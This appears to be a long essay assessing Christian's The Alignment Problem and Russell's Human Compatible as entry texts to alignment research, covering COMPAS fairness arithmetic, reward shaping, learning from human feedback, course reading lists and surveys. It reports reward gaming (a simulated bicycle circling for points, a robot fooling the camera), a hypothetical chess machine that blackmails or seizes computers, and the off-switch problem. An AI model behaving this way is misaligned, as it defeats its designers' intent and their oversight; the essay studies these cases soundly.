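- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the program rates high risk.

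In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the program correctly rates $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ of them high risk. For every correct high rating it gives $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ratings by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose the program has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for each of two groups of 3,000 people, but 50 per cent of one group reoffends and 40 per cent of the other does.

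| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 975 | 780 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 650 | 520 |
| All non-reoffenders | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A high rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is much more likely to get a high rating in the first group. The program could lower that group's false positive rate to 29 per cent and keep the PPV at 0.6, but it would then miss 57 per cent of the group's reoffenders instead of 35. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, the groups can't be equal on all three measures, and someone has to decide which inequality matters less.

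The base rates may be wrong, because court records contain arrests and convictions, not crimes. If half of each group reoffended, but the police caught all the reoffenders in one group and only four in five in the other, the records would show the base rates in the table, and the program's predictions would reflect how each group was policed as well as how often its members reoffended.

### The bicycle and the sum that cancels

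The Danish researchers' simulated bicycle rode in circles because it earned points for approaching its destination and lost none for riding away. Suppose it earned one point per metre of approach and rode in a circle four metres across. Each lap would take it four metres closer and then four metres further away, and earn it four points. Riding straight to a destination 100 metres away would earn 100 points in total. The circling bicycle would earn as much in 25 laps and could keep earning points indefinitely.

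To remove the loop, designers give each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the destination. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the program adds up its bonuses, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

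Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a lap that ends where it began earns no net bonus. With discounting, if the values of $\Phi$ are bounded, the term $\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks towards zero on a long ride, so every way of riding collects the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The bonus can't change which behaviour is best, but it still gives the program feedback along the way on whether it is getting closer to the goal.

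In short, Christian advises designers to reward states rather than actions. More precisely, they should reward the change in a state's value, because a program that earned a point for every second near its destination might learn to stay just short of it.

Christian finds the same mistake in a story about his friend Tom Griffiths, who praised his small daughter for sweeping up some rubbish. She tipped it back onto the floor to sweep it up again, which she would have had no reason to do if Griffiths had praised her for the clean floor instead.

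Designers add such bonuses because programs often learn nothing from a distant reward alone. In 2015 a single DeepMind program learned about 60 Atari games, most of them to a superhuman level, but scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before earning any points. A later program could play most of the game after researchers gave it extra reward for seeing images that were new to it. But when other researchers put a television screen in a maze, a novelty-seeking program stopped in front of it and watched. The cancelling sum prevents this kind of side effect only when the bonus has the right form, and it doesn't correct a main goal that is wrong to begin with.

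### The backflip and the person who knows it when she sees it

"Normativity" deals with aims that nobody can write down. Most people can't do a backflip or describe one as a series of forces on each joint, but they recognise one immediately. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues used this ability to recognise a backflip to train a simulated robot.

The robot starts by wriggling at random. A person watches two short clips of it and picks the one that looks slightly more like a backflip. The program adjusts a learned reward function so that her choice scores higher, practises to raise the robot's score, and shows her two new clips. After about 900 comparisons, which take roughly an hour, the robot does backflips and lands on its feet.

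Each choice between two clips gives the program at most one bit of information, so all her choices together tell it no more than about 112 letters of text could. She also keeps judging while the program learns, so if the robot finds a movement that scores well but looks wrong, she can mark it down in the next round.

Christian was very encouraged by the experiment but did not expect it to scale up easily. Judging which of two imaginary newspaper front pages from 2030 describes the happier world is much harder than choosing between two clips of a wriggling robot. People also judge only what they can see. He described an OpenAI robot that was supposed to move an object to a particular place but moved it to where it only looked right from the camera's angle.

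### What the cases have in common

In each case, designers used something they could measure in place of what they cared about. Records stood in for crime in a risk score, progress toward a destination for reaching it, and a clip that looked right for an actual backflip. These examples support the thesis as a claim about the form of the problem, and two of Christian's other examples support it as a claim about methods.

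In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. The car's software kept switching between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and predicted her path from scratch each time it switched. As far as Christian understood, the training data showed people crossing only at pedestrian crossings. He compared this to image recognition that fails on women of colour because the training photographs include too few of them. Fairness researchers study such gaps as under-representation, and safety researchers study them as distributional shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. Both would want more varied data and a system that becomes cautious when it is unsure.

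The other example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. In the records they were, but only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital following the model would have denied them that care. The researcher Rich Caruana and his colleagues caught the error because this model was made of rules they could read. Caruana realised that his neural network, trained on the same data, must have learned the same thing where nobody could see it. A way of looking inside the network would help both patients who want an explanation and engineers looking for hidden faults.

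### Where they differ

Christian's thesis is weakest on COMPAS, because "doing what we want" doesn't specify who "we" are, and defendants, victims, judges and the public want different things. This problem doesn't arise with the bicycle, since nobody disputes where it should go, or with the backflip, which one person can judge. Even if COMPAS did exactly what its maker intended, the maker would still have had to choose between the two kinds of fairness. Christian knew about this gap and planned a tenth chapter on conflicting values and the theory of how groups make choices, but he ran out of time and space when the book was already about 18 months late.

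The cases also respond differently to better technology, which reduces harm from incompetence but increases harm from a wrong goal. If the PPV in the table rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and the program still missed 35 per cent of reoffenders, the false positive rates would fall to about 7 and 5 per cent, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 14 percentage points to about 2. A better bicycle rider, by contrast, would circle faster and earn more points.

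Long-term safety researchers worry mostly about wrong goals, but fairness researchers deal with both kinds of harm. If arrest records reflect biased policing, a program that gets better at predicting arrests will reproduce the bias more faithfully. Similarly, if a company trains a hiring program on its decisions from the 1990s, a program that imitates them perfectly will keep hiring the same kinds of people. These cases are closer to the bicycle than to the Uber car, which gives Christian's argument some support.

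The most serious difference is whether people can recover from a failure. A court can stop using a program like COMPAS, although it can't give back the months someone spent in jail. Journalists and researchers can study the harm and demand a better system. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligent machine, none of this would be possible. Safety researchers therefore can't rely on learning from public failures in that case and have to find the fault before it does any damage.

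Christian discusses a precautionary principle under which uncertain systems would avoid irreversible or high-impact actions, in a passage quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* (2025). DeepMind researchers tested the idea in a game where a program can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. When penalized for moves it can't undo, the program pushes boxes into corners only if it can't finish the level any other way. Similarly, a court can issue an injunction to prevent irreparable harm while it decides a case.

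### Objections from fairness and safety researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes an objection that many fairness researchers make to work on existential risk. These researchers argue that speculation about unlikely catastrophes takes limited money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and that justice then has to wait until the speculative risks have gone away.

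Christian gives a third of his book to present harms, so it would be unfair to accuse him of ignoring them. He also thought in 2021 that long-term safety was getting only a tiny amount of attention. But calling the first part an "on-ramp" invites a similar complaint, because a reader could conclude that a wrongly jailed defendant matters mainly as a warning about superintelligence. That would be a fair complaint about the book's emphasis, but it wouldn't show that the problems are unrelated.

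Fairness researchers might also say that Christian makes COMPAS look too much like an engineering fault, and that asking how to align a risk score assumes courts should use one. But Christian quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls machine learning the wrong tool in many areas where people want to change the world, because it predicts a future that looks like the past. So the book leaves room for not building such systems at all, although its subject is how to build them better.

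Roytburg and Miller report the opposite complaint from the engineering side, that research on ethics often ends in calls for justice or inclusion that nobody can turn into a training method. The COMPAS formula is a good counterexample, because fairness researchers made their ideas exact enough to prove that they conflict, and no training method can get around that proof.

Other safety researchers doubt that lessons from today's software carry over to machines that could outwit people. In Rob Wiblin's summary for 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that AI may improve very fast and that nobody can make current approaches safe as they become more powerful. Christian disagreed, expecting gradual progress in systems continuous with present-day machine learning. He thought the evidence so far showed that researchers could align the systems they had. He was still glad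 that the institute existed, and said he would rest easier if several hundred people worked on its concerns instead of about 25.

Much of the disagreement over the thesis is about this forecast. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from the failures of each generation of systems, and practical experience from fairness research is very useful. If a system could become dangerous before it had failed in a way researchers could learn from, the two fields would still describe the problem in the same way, but experience with one would be poor preparation for the other.

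### Whether the two fields work together

Christian told 80,000 Hours that safety and fairness researchers were writing more papers together. Roytburg and Miller measured how often this happens. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609, or 9.5 per cent, both.

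They then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent when they randomly shuffled the labels.

The separation is real, but other figures in the same study make it look less severe. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent counted as mixed. This probably overstates how many people work in both fields, because one keyword from the other field is enough to make an author mixed, but it doesn't suggest that the fields are closed to each other. Roytburg and Miller also stress the reliance on a few go-betweens, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors account for 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. With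 shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing with a great many others.

The 83.1 per cent figure covers the whole period, so it can't test Christian's impression that collaboration was increasing. Co-authorship also doesn't show how much the fields read or cite each other. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this, and describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation. They think the problems overlap enough that the fields should unite, which is close to Christian's view, but their data are evidence against the idea that the researchers already form one community.

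In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and sorted the risks in them into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included papers on machines that tamper with their own rewards and the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting safety as mainly about existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt such risks resist safety measures.

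The review's findings depend a lot on its search method. It looked for AI papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many papers on making classifiers reliable. It kept only papers that gave safety as a motive, but it left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and its search ended in November 2023. So the review is good evidence that safety research is broad, but weaker evidence about how much of it goes to each topic.

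Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh unify AI safety somewhat differently from Christian. They connect it more to aviation, medicine and other fields with long experience of preventing accidents than to fairness research. Christian starts from present harms to lead readers towards superintelligence, while they want existential risk to be one concern among many, though still an important one.

### What the manuscript's date left out

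Christian handed in the manuscript in 2019, so his account of bias in language is about word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program learns these numbers from the other words that appear near each word. Subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "nurse", because the text the program learned from contains that stereotype.

Researchers found a way to remove some of this. They look for a direction $g$, of length 1, that separates male words from female ones, and subtract from each word's list $w$ the part that lies along it:

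$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g.$$

If $g = (1, 0)$ and "nurse" is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the corrected list is $(0, 0.8)$, which has no gender component. The formula doesn't determine which words need correcting. Christian's example is "rabbi", which has a gender in Orthodox Judaism but not in Reform. After correction, one system also treated "grandmothered in" and "grandfathered in" as equally suitable.

The moral problem is the same in 2026, but the technique is harder to apply to Transformers. A Transformer gives a word different numbers in different sentences, so there is no single list of numbers to correct for each word. Christian said in 2021 that tools for looking inside Transformers were perhaps five years behind what the models could do.

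He also noticed that GPT-3 did not fit the usual theoretical picture, in which a person builds a robot to do what that person wants. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and could cut off anyone's access, and users could not retrain it at will. A company, its customers and everyone affected by what the customers do may want different things from the model. This problem is the subject of the missing tenth chapter, and products released after the book made it more pressing.

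The book mentions deception only a few times, and briefly. In 2021 Christian was more worried about what he called bullshit, when a system produces whatever works without any idea of what is true. He thought researchers would have a long time to deal with that before deliberate deception became a concern. By 2025 Roytburg and Miller listed deceptive or scheming behaviour among the central subjects of safety research, which a newcomer who relied on the book would not expect.

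Christian's example of a robot learning to do a backflip from human feedback has aged better. He regarded it as a link between older work on inferring goals and the alignment research of 2021, when OpenAI was already using human feedback to train language models to summarise. The book uses the robot to explain how the method works, but readers have to learn elsewhere that it became a standard way to train chatbots.

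### How researchers reviewed it

Rohin Shah's review of Christian's book appeared the day the book was published. He already knew most of the ideas, and often who had thought of them, but he enjoyed reading how those people came up with them. He compared the book to a well-organised literature survey that is also fun to read.

Shah observed that in "Agency", Christian doesn't always connect his examples to the problems that safety researchers discuss. This matters more for beginners than for Shah, who thought that "a knowledgeable reader" could make the connections. For example, Christian describes a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which creatures inherited their reward functions. Creatures that liked trees survived, because trees hid them from predators. As they aged, they became so good at staying near trees that they never left to eat, and starved. Evolution did not remove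 the trait, because they had already reproduced.

Shah presents this as an example of inner alignment, because evolution selected for survival but produced creatures that wanted trees. A newcomer to the field may remember the story without realising that it illustrates one of the field's main problems.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, was sceptical at first because he thought most writers who concentrate on today's AI miss how large a catastrophe smarter machines could cause. In his 2021 *Book review*, he concluded that Christian had avoided this mistake by making readers wonder whether present errors were signs of a much larger problem. He found few errors in the book and called it an excellent first introduction to AI risks for almost anyone. But he couldn't tell how serious Christian thought the threat was, which is a drawback of persuading through stories. Christian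 was more open in interviews, describing himself as more hopeful than not.

McCluskey's main technical complaint was about curricula, which train a system on easy examples before hard ones. He suspected that they mostly made up for weak systems and would matter less as developers used more computing power. He also disliked a proposal to let users inspect and correct a platform's model of their preferences so that, for instance, a recovering alcoholic could stop seeing alcohol ads. He expected such a rule to force companies to simplify their systems and make their recommendations worse.

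Both reviewers already knew the subject and were recommending the book to others, so they could vouch for its accuracy but could only guess what a beginner would learn from it. Virginia Dignum, who works on AI ethics and responsible AI, also reviewed the book favourably in *Nature*.

### How widely people use the word "alignment"

Christian credits Russell with first using "alignment" for this problem, in 2014. Russell borrowed the word from economists, who had been asking since the 1980s how to align the incentives of the two parties to a contract. Christian has since applied the term outside computing, telling 80,000 Hours that climate change and inequality are alignment problems because societies chose targets such as GDP and quarterly profit and pursued them in ways that harmed whatever they left out.

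Wiblin objected that people have long known about climate change, and that it continues because some groups benefit from it and the others can't coordinate, not because somebody overlooked a variable. Christian agreed that this was fair. Using the word "alignment" so broadly is risky because a better objective helps only when a bad objective caused the problem.

Researchers still disagree about how much "alignment" covers. Roytburg and Miller use the term for both AI safety and AI ethics, and say that safety researchers treat it as a problem of control and ethics researchers as one of justice. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts 69,290 research papers by subject. It groups misalignment with frontier AI safety and puts ethics and fairness in a separate class. Truthfulness, reliability and explainability form another class, except that explanations for the people a system affects count as ethics.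 Work inspired by the pneumonia model could therefore count as ethics if it was meant for patients, or as explainability if it was meant for engineers.

The word has also reached people outside AI research. In the Lieber Institute review, Benjamin Zeskind, a US Army lawyer, applies Christian's book to weapons that choose their own targets, a subject Christian barely mentions. Zeskind points out that soldiers have to act on what their commander intends, which may change with a single phone call, and that the law of war requires them to weigh military advantage against civilian harm without putting numbers on either. He writes that giving a weapon numbers for such judgements would be "high-stakes guesswork". He uses "the alignment problem" to make a broader point, that reinforcement learning can't determine what people ought to value. He also warns that such learning involves many failures.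 The Danish researchers could run their simulation as often as they liked, but a weapon that learned by trial and error in the field would kill people when it made mistakes.

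## Where courses, career guides and reading lists place the two books

A US Army lawyer can make good use of *The Alignment Problem* without taking a step towards AI research, so having many readers doesn't make a book an entry text, a work that someone reads at the start of a path into research. An entry text should pass four tests:

1. People read it near the start of that path.
2. Those who train researchers assign it.
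3. It leads on to research papers.
4. Some readers change their work after reading it.

Reading lists show what trainers assign and which papers come next, but only readers can say when they read a book and what they did afterwards.

A persuasive book argues that a problem is real, a survey describes the people working on it and their methods, and a textbook teaches students to solve problems, usually with exercises. *Human Compatible* is largely a persuasive book. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI*, from August 2022, includes it alongside a *Vox* article for general readers and Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*. *The Alignment Problem* is closer to a survey, as Rohin Shah noted in his review. Either could still be an entry text, since a reader convinced by Russell may go on to read his papers.

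### The AGI Safety Fundamentals course

The fullest record of what trainers assign comes from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that Effective Altruism Cambridge began running in 2021. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, designed the curriculum. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the announcement for the early 2022 course, the previous cohort had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Participants met weekly in groups of four to six to discuss the readings, then worked on their own projects.

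Three versions of the reading list survive from the first two years. *Technical AI Safety Reading List* is someone's adaptation of the early syllabus, with entries up to spring 2021, so it may differ from what the first participants read. The announcement lists the core readings as of November 2021, and Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* has the list from the end of 2022.

| | Spring 2021, adapted | November 2021 | End of 2022 |
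|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* | Optional, and only as Shah's newsletter summary | Not a core reading | Not in the weekly readings |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Not listed | Not a core reading | Not in the weekly readings |
| Assistance games | Short summary required, 2016 paper optional | Introduced in the notes for week 4 | 2016 paper last of 12 further readings |
| The backflip experiment | Required | Core reading | Core reading |

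No version required participants to read either book, and Russell's proposal also became less prominent. The adapted list required a summary of CHAI's research agenda that ran to under 1,500 words. By the end of 2022, the 2016 paper on assistance games was the last of the further readings on learning from humans. Ngo wrote in a note that the method might work even on tasks that people can't evaluate, but that the theory behind this requires "implausibly accurate models of human (ir)rationality".

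That month's participants did have to read a 2015 essay by Paul Christiano, who argued that the usual techniques probably can't infer human values reliably. Those who knew about assistance games then had an exercise on whether the framework helped with Christiano's problem. All participants therefore read about a serious difficulty for Russell's approach, but they had to read further to learn about the approach itself.

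The material in Christian's book fared better. The backflip experiment, which he uses to explain learning from human feedback, stayed on the main list throughout. From November 2021, Ngo also assigned an article by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues about systems that exploit badly written rewards, like the Danish bicycle. Readers of *The Alignment Problem* would have found both readings familiar and could have gone straight from Christian's stories to the research behind them. But the course didn't refer anyone to his book, so readers had to make that connection themselves.

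Length explains part of the omission. Ngo expected participants to spend about two hours a week preparing. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word book takes 400 minutes to read, which is more than three weeks of preparation. But he could have assigned one chapter, as he did with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose seventh chapter stayed on the core list through 2022. He was also willing to use other people's writing. In a discussion below the announcement, he said he hadn't had time to write much new material himself.

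He probably thought shorter pieces worked better. He designed the course around what would have most helped his past self, and he called a podcast conversation between Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky "probably the best standalone resource for ..."

In the same discussion, a former participant said the course had corrected a popular idea they used to hold, that because an AI system involves an objective function, a superintelligent one would have to pursue that function as its goal. One of Ngo's essays showed them that this didn't have to be true. The participant associated the assumption with Yudkowsky and the blog *Wait But Why*, but it is also close to Russell's standard model, and anyone who took it from *Human Compatible* could have benefited from the same lesson.

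Ngo's choices also affected people who never took the course. In October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism put his curriculum first on a page of resources for people who organise local groups. By then BlueDot Impact, which grew out of Effective Altruism Cambridge, had taken over the course. Reynolds (2023), in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, put the workload at about 30 hours over eight weeks. Two of those weeks covered ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The lists are good evidence of what newcomers had to read, but weaker evidence of what other researchers thought of the two books, because so much depended on one person's judgement.

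### Guides for people entering the field

*Human Compatible* has a clearer place in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, a guide that Neel Nanda drafted around 2021 after several months of trying to get into alignment work himself. He wrote it for people who understood why alignment might matter but wanted to know what researchers do. He assumed that these readers already knew a good introduction, such as *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* or Ngo's essays *AGI Safety from First Principles*.

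The guide then describes the main lines of research and links to work on each. Nanda counted Russell's assistance games among the three most prominent plans for building safe AGI. Another was debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. The third was iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into parts, gives them to copies of a weak system, and trains a stronger system to imitate the result.

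Someone could therefore read Russell's book, learn from Nanda where the proposal fits in the field, and go on to the 2016 paper. This is good evidence that the book could lead readers to research papers, but weaker evidence that the book was necessary, because any of the three introductions would do. Nanda also abandoned the guide unfinished and now labels it "extremely out of date".

The early version of CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* shows what Russell's centre wanted future researchers to read before he had written a popular book. Its newest entries date from 2016, so it can't show where CHAI would place *Human Compatible*. Most of its 14 categories are technical, but CHAI was also willing to recommend a bestseller. It gave 11 of the 15 chapters of *Superintelligence* the highest priority, along with Andrew Ng's lecture notes on machine learning. Russell's own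 work, including the off-switch paper and the third edition of his textbook with Norvig, came one level below.

80,000 Hours put more weight on practical skills in its guide to careers in technical safety research, from around 2023. It estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. It advised anyone who wanted to join them to learn to program in Python, study calculus and linear algebra, and understand how developers train neural networks. Knowledge of AI safety came after that, and some engineering jobs needed little of it. Since universities probably didn't teach the subject yet, people would have to study it on their own.

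A popular book can't replace much of this preparation. 80,000 Hours stressed that people get good at maths by solving problems, and neither Russell nor Christian sets any. But either book could help someone decide whether the preparation is worth the effort. That decision comes before most of the steps in the guide, so a book could matter a great deal to a future researcher without being part of their training.

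### Reading lists in 2026

Student groups still run introductory courses like the one Ngo designed, but some have changed the format. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group, sets no work outside its weekly meetings, so it cannot assign either book whole.

The subjects taught have changed too. In 2021, Effective Altruism Cambridge spent the first half of its course on the motivations and arguments behind AGI safety. MIT AI Alignment also promises "evidence for misalignment" and covers forecasts based on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Russell and Christian had to rely more on thought experiments, small simulations and the failures of narrow systems, while a teacher in 2026 can show students what more capable systems have done.

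The course still covers some of the books' material. One week is on outer alignment, the gap between the goals designers intend and those they specify, which the stories of King Midas and the Danish bicycle illustrate. The same week covers learning from human feedback. The next week turns to inner alignment, which Shah found missing from Russell's account and which Christian illustrates without always connecting his examples to it. A newcomer who has read both books would therefore be well prepared for the week on outer alignment but less prepared for the one on inner alignment.

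One group at one university is a small sample, but the 2026 version of *Self study*, a directory of resources for people learning alone, also has plenty for readers who want more than an introduction. It lists CHAI's bibliography, the curriculum of ARENA, a programme that trains research engineers, and the discussion topics of MATS, which places new researchers with mentors. People can follow the curricula whether or not a popular book first interested them in the subject.

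Individuals still recommend *Human Compatible* as a place to start. In 2026, queelius's *Minds and Machines*, a personal reading list on alignment and its philosophical background, marked it as a book for beginners. queelius cited Russell's idea that a machine should be uncertain about its objective, which has lasted better than his forecasts about how researchers would build AI. A personal list shows that someone values the book, but it gives little evidence of how people train researchers.

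Comparing these lists with those of 2021 and 2022 doesn't show that the two books have fallen out of favour, because the earlier courses already did without them. The supply of alternatives has changed more, since a newcomer in 2026 can choose from several structured curricula that start from current systems.

### Lists for general readers and university teaching

The two books appear together more often on lists for people who don't plan to do research, where the usual next step is another popular book. *Books about AI safety*, an FAQ page from late 2023 or later, recommends them to readers with no prior knowledge, alongside Darren McKee's introduction *Uncontrollable* (2023). *AI Book Recs*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists both under "General AI", together with Ruha Benjamin's *Viral Justice* and Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, a history of the people who built the technology.

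Teachers also quote *Human Compatible* without assigning it. CUEA, a student group, opened the syllabus of its AI safety reading group with quotations from Stephen Hawking, Alan Turing and Russell's book. A quotation from a leading computer scientist can persuade students to take the subject seriously even if they don't read the book.

*Responsible AI*, a set of slides from the University of California, Davis, goes further and presents the core of Russell's argument in a single lecture. It covers the standard model, Russell's three principles and the coffee robot that disables its off switch, along with errors by ChatGPT and a 2023 news story about Microsoft's chatbot. The slides credit Russell but don't mention *Human Compatible*, so the lecturer may have taken the material from the book, Russell's textbook or one of Russell's talks.

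These cases can't show how common such teaching is. A better measure would be the number of university syllabuses that include each book. Open Syllabus' *About OS* explains how the project produces this kind of figure. Its software searches syllabuses for possible citations and compares them with library catalogues. It agrees with human readers a little over 90 per cent of the time and misses some of the remaining titles. Even a perfect count would miss a lecture like the one at Davis, where students learn the ideas but have no book to read.

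### Russell's textbook

Computer science students may be more likely to meet Russell's argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, than in *Human Compatible*. Earlier editions defined the goal of AI as building systems that maximise expected utility, with designers supplying the objective. In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig drop the assumption that the objective is fixed and known to the system.

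Students read in the first chapter of *Artificial Intelligence* that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run". The chapter's main example is a self-driving car. A car whose only objective is safety should never leave the garage, because any journey carries some risk from other drivers. A useful car needs an objective that balances this risk against getting somewhere, and that also covers how much it may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake. Designers who get the balance wrong in a simulation can reset the car and try again, but on a real road someone may be hurt before they can correct the mistake.

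Russell and Norvig also show that even winning at chess can be an incomplete objective. A machine with only that objective, if it could act outside the game, might blackmail its opponent or take over other computers to get more computing power.

The alternative is spread across later chapters. Chapter 16 covers the off-switch problem, chapter 18 assistance games and chapter 22 inverse reinforcement learning. Chapter 27 discusses why people's preferences are hard to infer from their choices and may not be consistent.

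*Artificial Intelligence* gives little space to unknown preferences, inverse reinforcement learning or assistance games. In the American edition, the section on unknown preferences takes up about four pages and the one on inverse reinforcement learning about three. The chapters run to more than a thousand pages, according to the contents of the Global Edition. Assistance games don't have a main section. The robotics chapter adds about seven pages on robots and people, and Anca Dragan, who worked on the 2016 assistance games paper, contributed to that chapter. A student can spend most of a course using the standard model after learning in the first week that it is inadequate. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that nearly all the technical material in their textbook follows that model, because nearly all AI research has.

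The textbook has 28 chapters, and each takes about a week of lectures. A one-semester course has time for roughly half, so Russell and Norvig suggest that such courses choose among them. Teachers are more likely to include the introduction than any particular later chapter, so many more students probably encounter the criticism of the standard model than the alternative, assistance games.

Pearson, the publisher, says that more than 1,500 universities use *Artificial Intelligence*, but this figure doesn't show how many teach the fourth edition. That edition's preface already mentioned a list of over 1,400 schools that had used the book, and those schools must have used earlier editions. Even a small share of the 1,500 would give the fourth edition a large audience. If one in ten taught it to 50 students a year, 7,500 students would use it annually, 50 times the size of the 2021 AGI Safety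 Fundamentals cohort.

Russell's ideas have therefore probably reached more technical students through the textbook than through *Human Compatible*, although nobody has counted either group. The textbook covers them in a shorter and more technical form, with equations, online exercises and end-of-chapter notes on the research literature. It does better than either popular book on two of the tests for an entry text, whether teachers assign it and whether it leads readers to papers.

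However, the teachers are training computer scientists in general, and most of their students need the textbook for search, logic or machine learning. People who pick up *Human Compatible* have chosen to spend several hours on the problem of control, so a much smaller group of them could produce as many alignment researchers as a large class assigned a few pages.

The textbook is also getting old. Pearson published the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2020 and had not replaced it by 2026. The Global Edition released in July 2024 is still the fourth. The book's section on the Transformer is about three pages long, no longer than the one on inverse reinforcement learning. Students who want to know how developers use human feedback to train a chatbot have to look elsewhere, as they do after reading *Human Compatible*.

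## What newcomers to research say they read

Most students who use Russell's textbook will never work on alignment. Only people who went into the field can say whether they read *Human Compatible* or *The Alignment Problem* early on, and whether either book changed what they did. Funders and training programmes have surveyed these people several times, and some readers have written about how they became interested in alignment.

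### Surveys of what drew people in

Open Philanthropy, which gave CHAI its first grant, ran the most detailed survey between September and November 2020. It wanted to know what had led people into work aimed at improving the long-run future, which includes AI safety. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, says invitations went mostly to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers knew and expected to do unusually valuable work. At most 217 people answered any one question.

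Open Philanthropy asked about influences in two ways. Respondents first listed anything since their teens that had raised their expected positive impact on the world above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, then chose the four most important. Later, the survey listed 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups and asked of each, "How did this influence affect you?" Open Philanthropy scored the answers from −10 ("Hindered my positive impact a lot") to 10 ("Helped me a lot to have positive impact").

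Respondents gave written works 20 to 30 per cent of the credit among the 34 listed influences, and organisations 60 to 70 per cent. Written works had a smaller share in the open question, where respondents named 867 top factors. About 38 per cent of these were particular people, organisations, works or discussion groups. Works made up roughly 15 per cent of that group, so books, blogs and articles together account for only about 50 of the 867. Many of the other answers were things like a supportive family or an altruistic temperament.

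Rose singles out Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer as authors whose writing did well on several measures, but not Russell or Christian. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure, so the scores of less influential works aren't public. But it reports that the open question revealed no major influence missing from its list. The closest was the blog *Wait But Why*, which was important to just a few people. So each book either was on the list and didn't stand out, or was left off and few respondents mentioned it.

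The survey is weak evidence about the books' influence, because it came too early. Christian's book came out while people were filling in the questionnaire, and Russell's had been out for about a year. Rose thinks most of the influences people reported dated from 2015 to 2018. The counts are also small. Three of the five organisations that respondents named most often as top factors got fewer than 16 mentions each, so a book that had changed five respondents' careers would hardly have shown up.

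Surveys of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, reach about ten times as many people. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 21.5 per cent of respondents said books about effective altruism were among the things that had most increased their ability to have a positive impact. Personal contacts were the most common answer, at 38.7 per cent. In *EA Survey 2022*, 13.1 per cent said they had first heard of the movement through a book, article or blog post.

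These categories combine too many titles to separate *Human Compatible* from *The Alignment Problem*, or either from a book about charity. In one round of the movement's surveys, Singer was the name people mentioned most often in their comments, appearing in 17.6 per cent of them. Many members work on poverty or animal welfare, so how they found the movement doesn't show how anyone came to work on AI.

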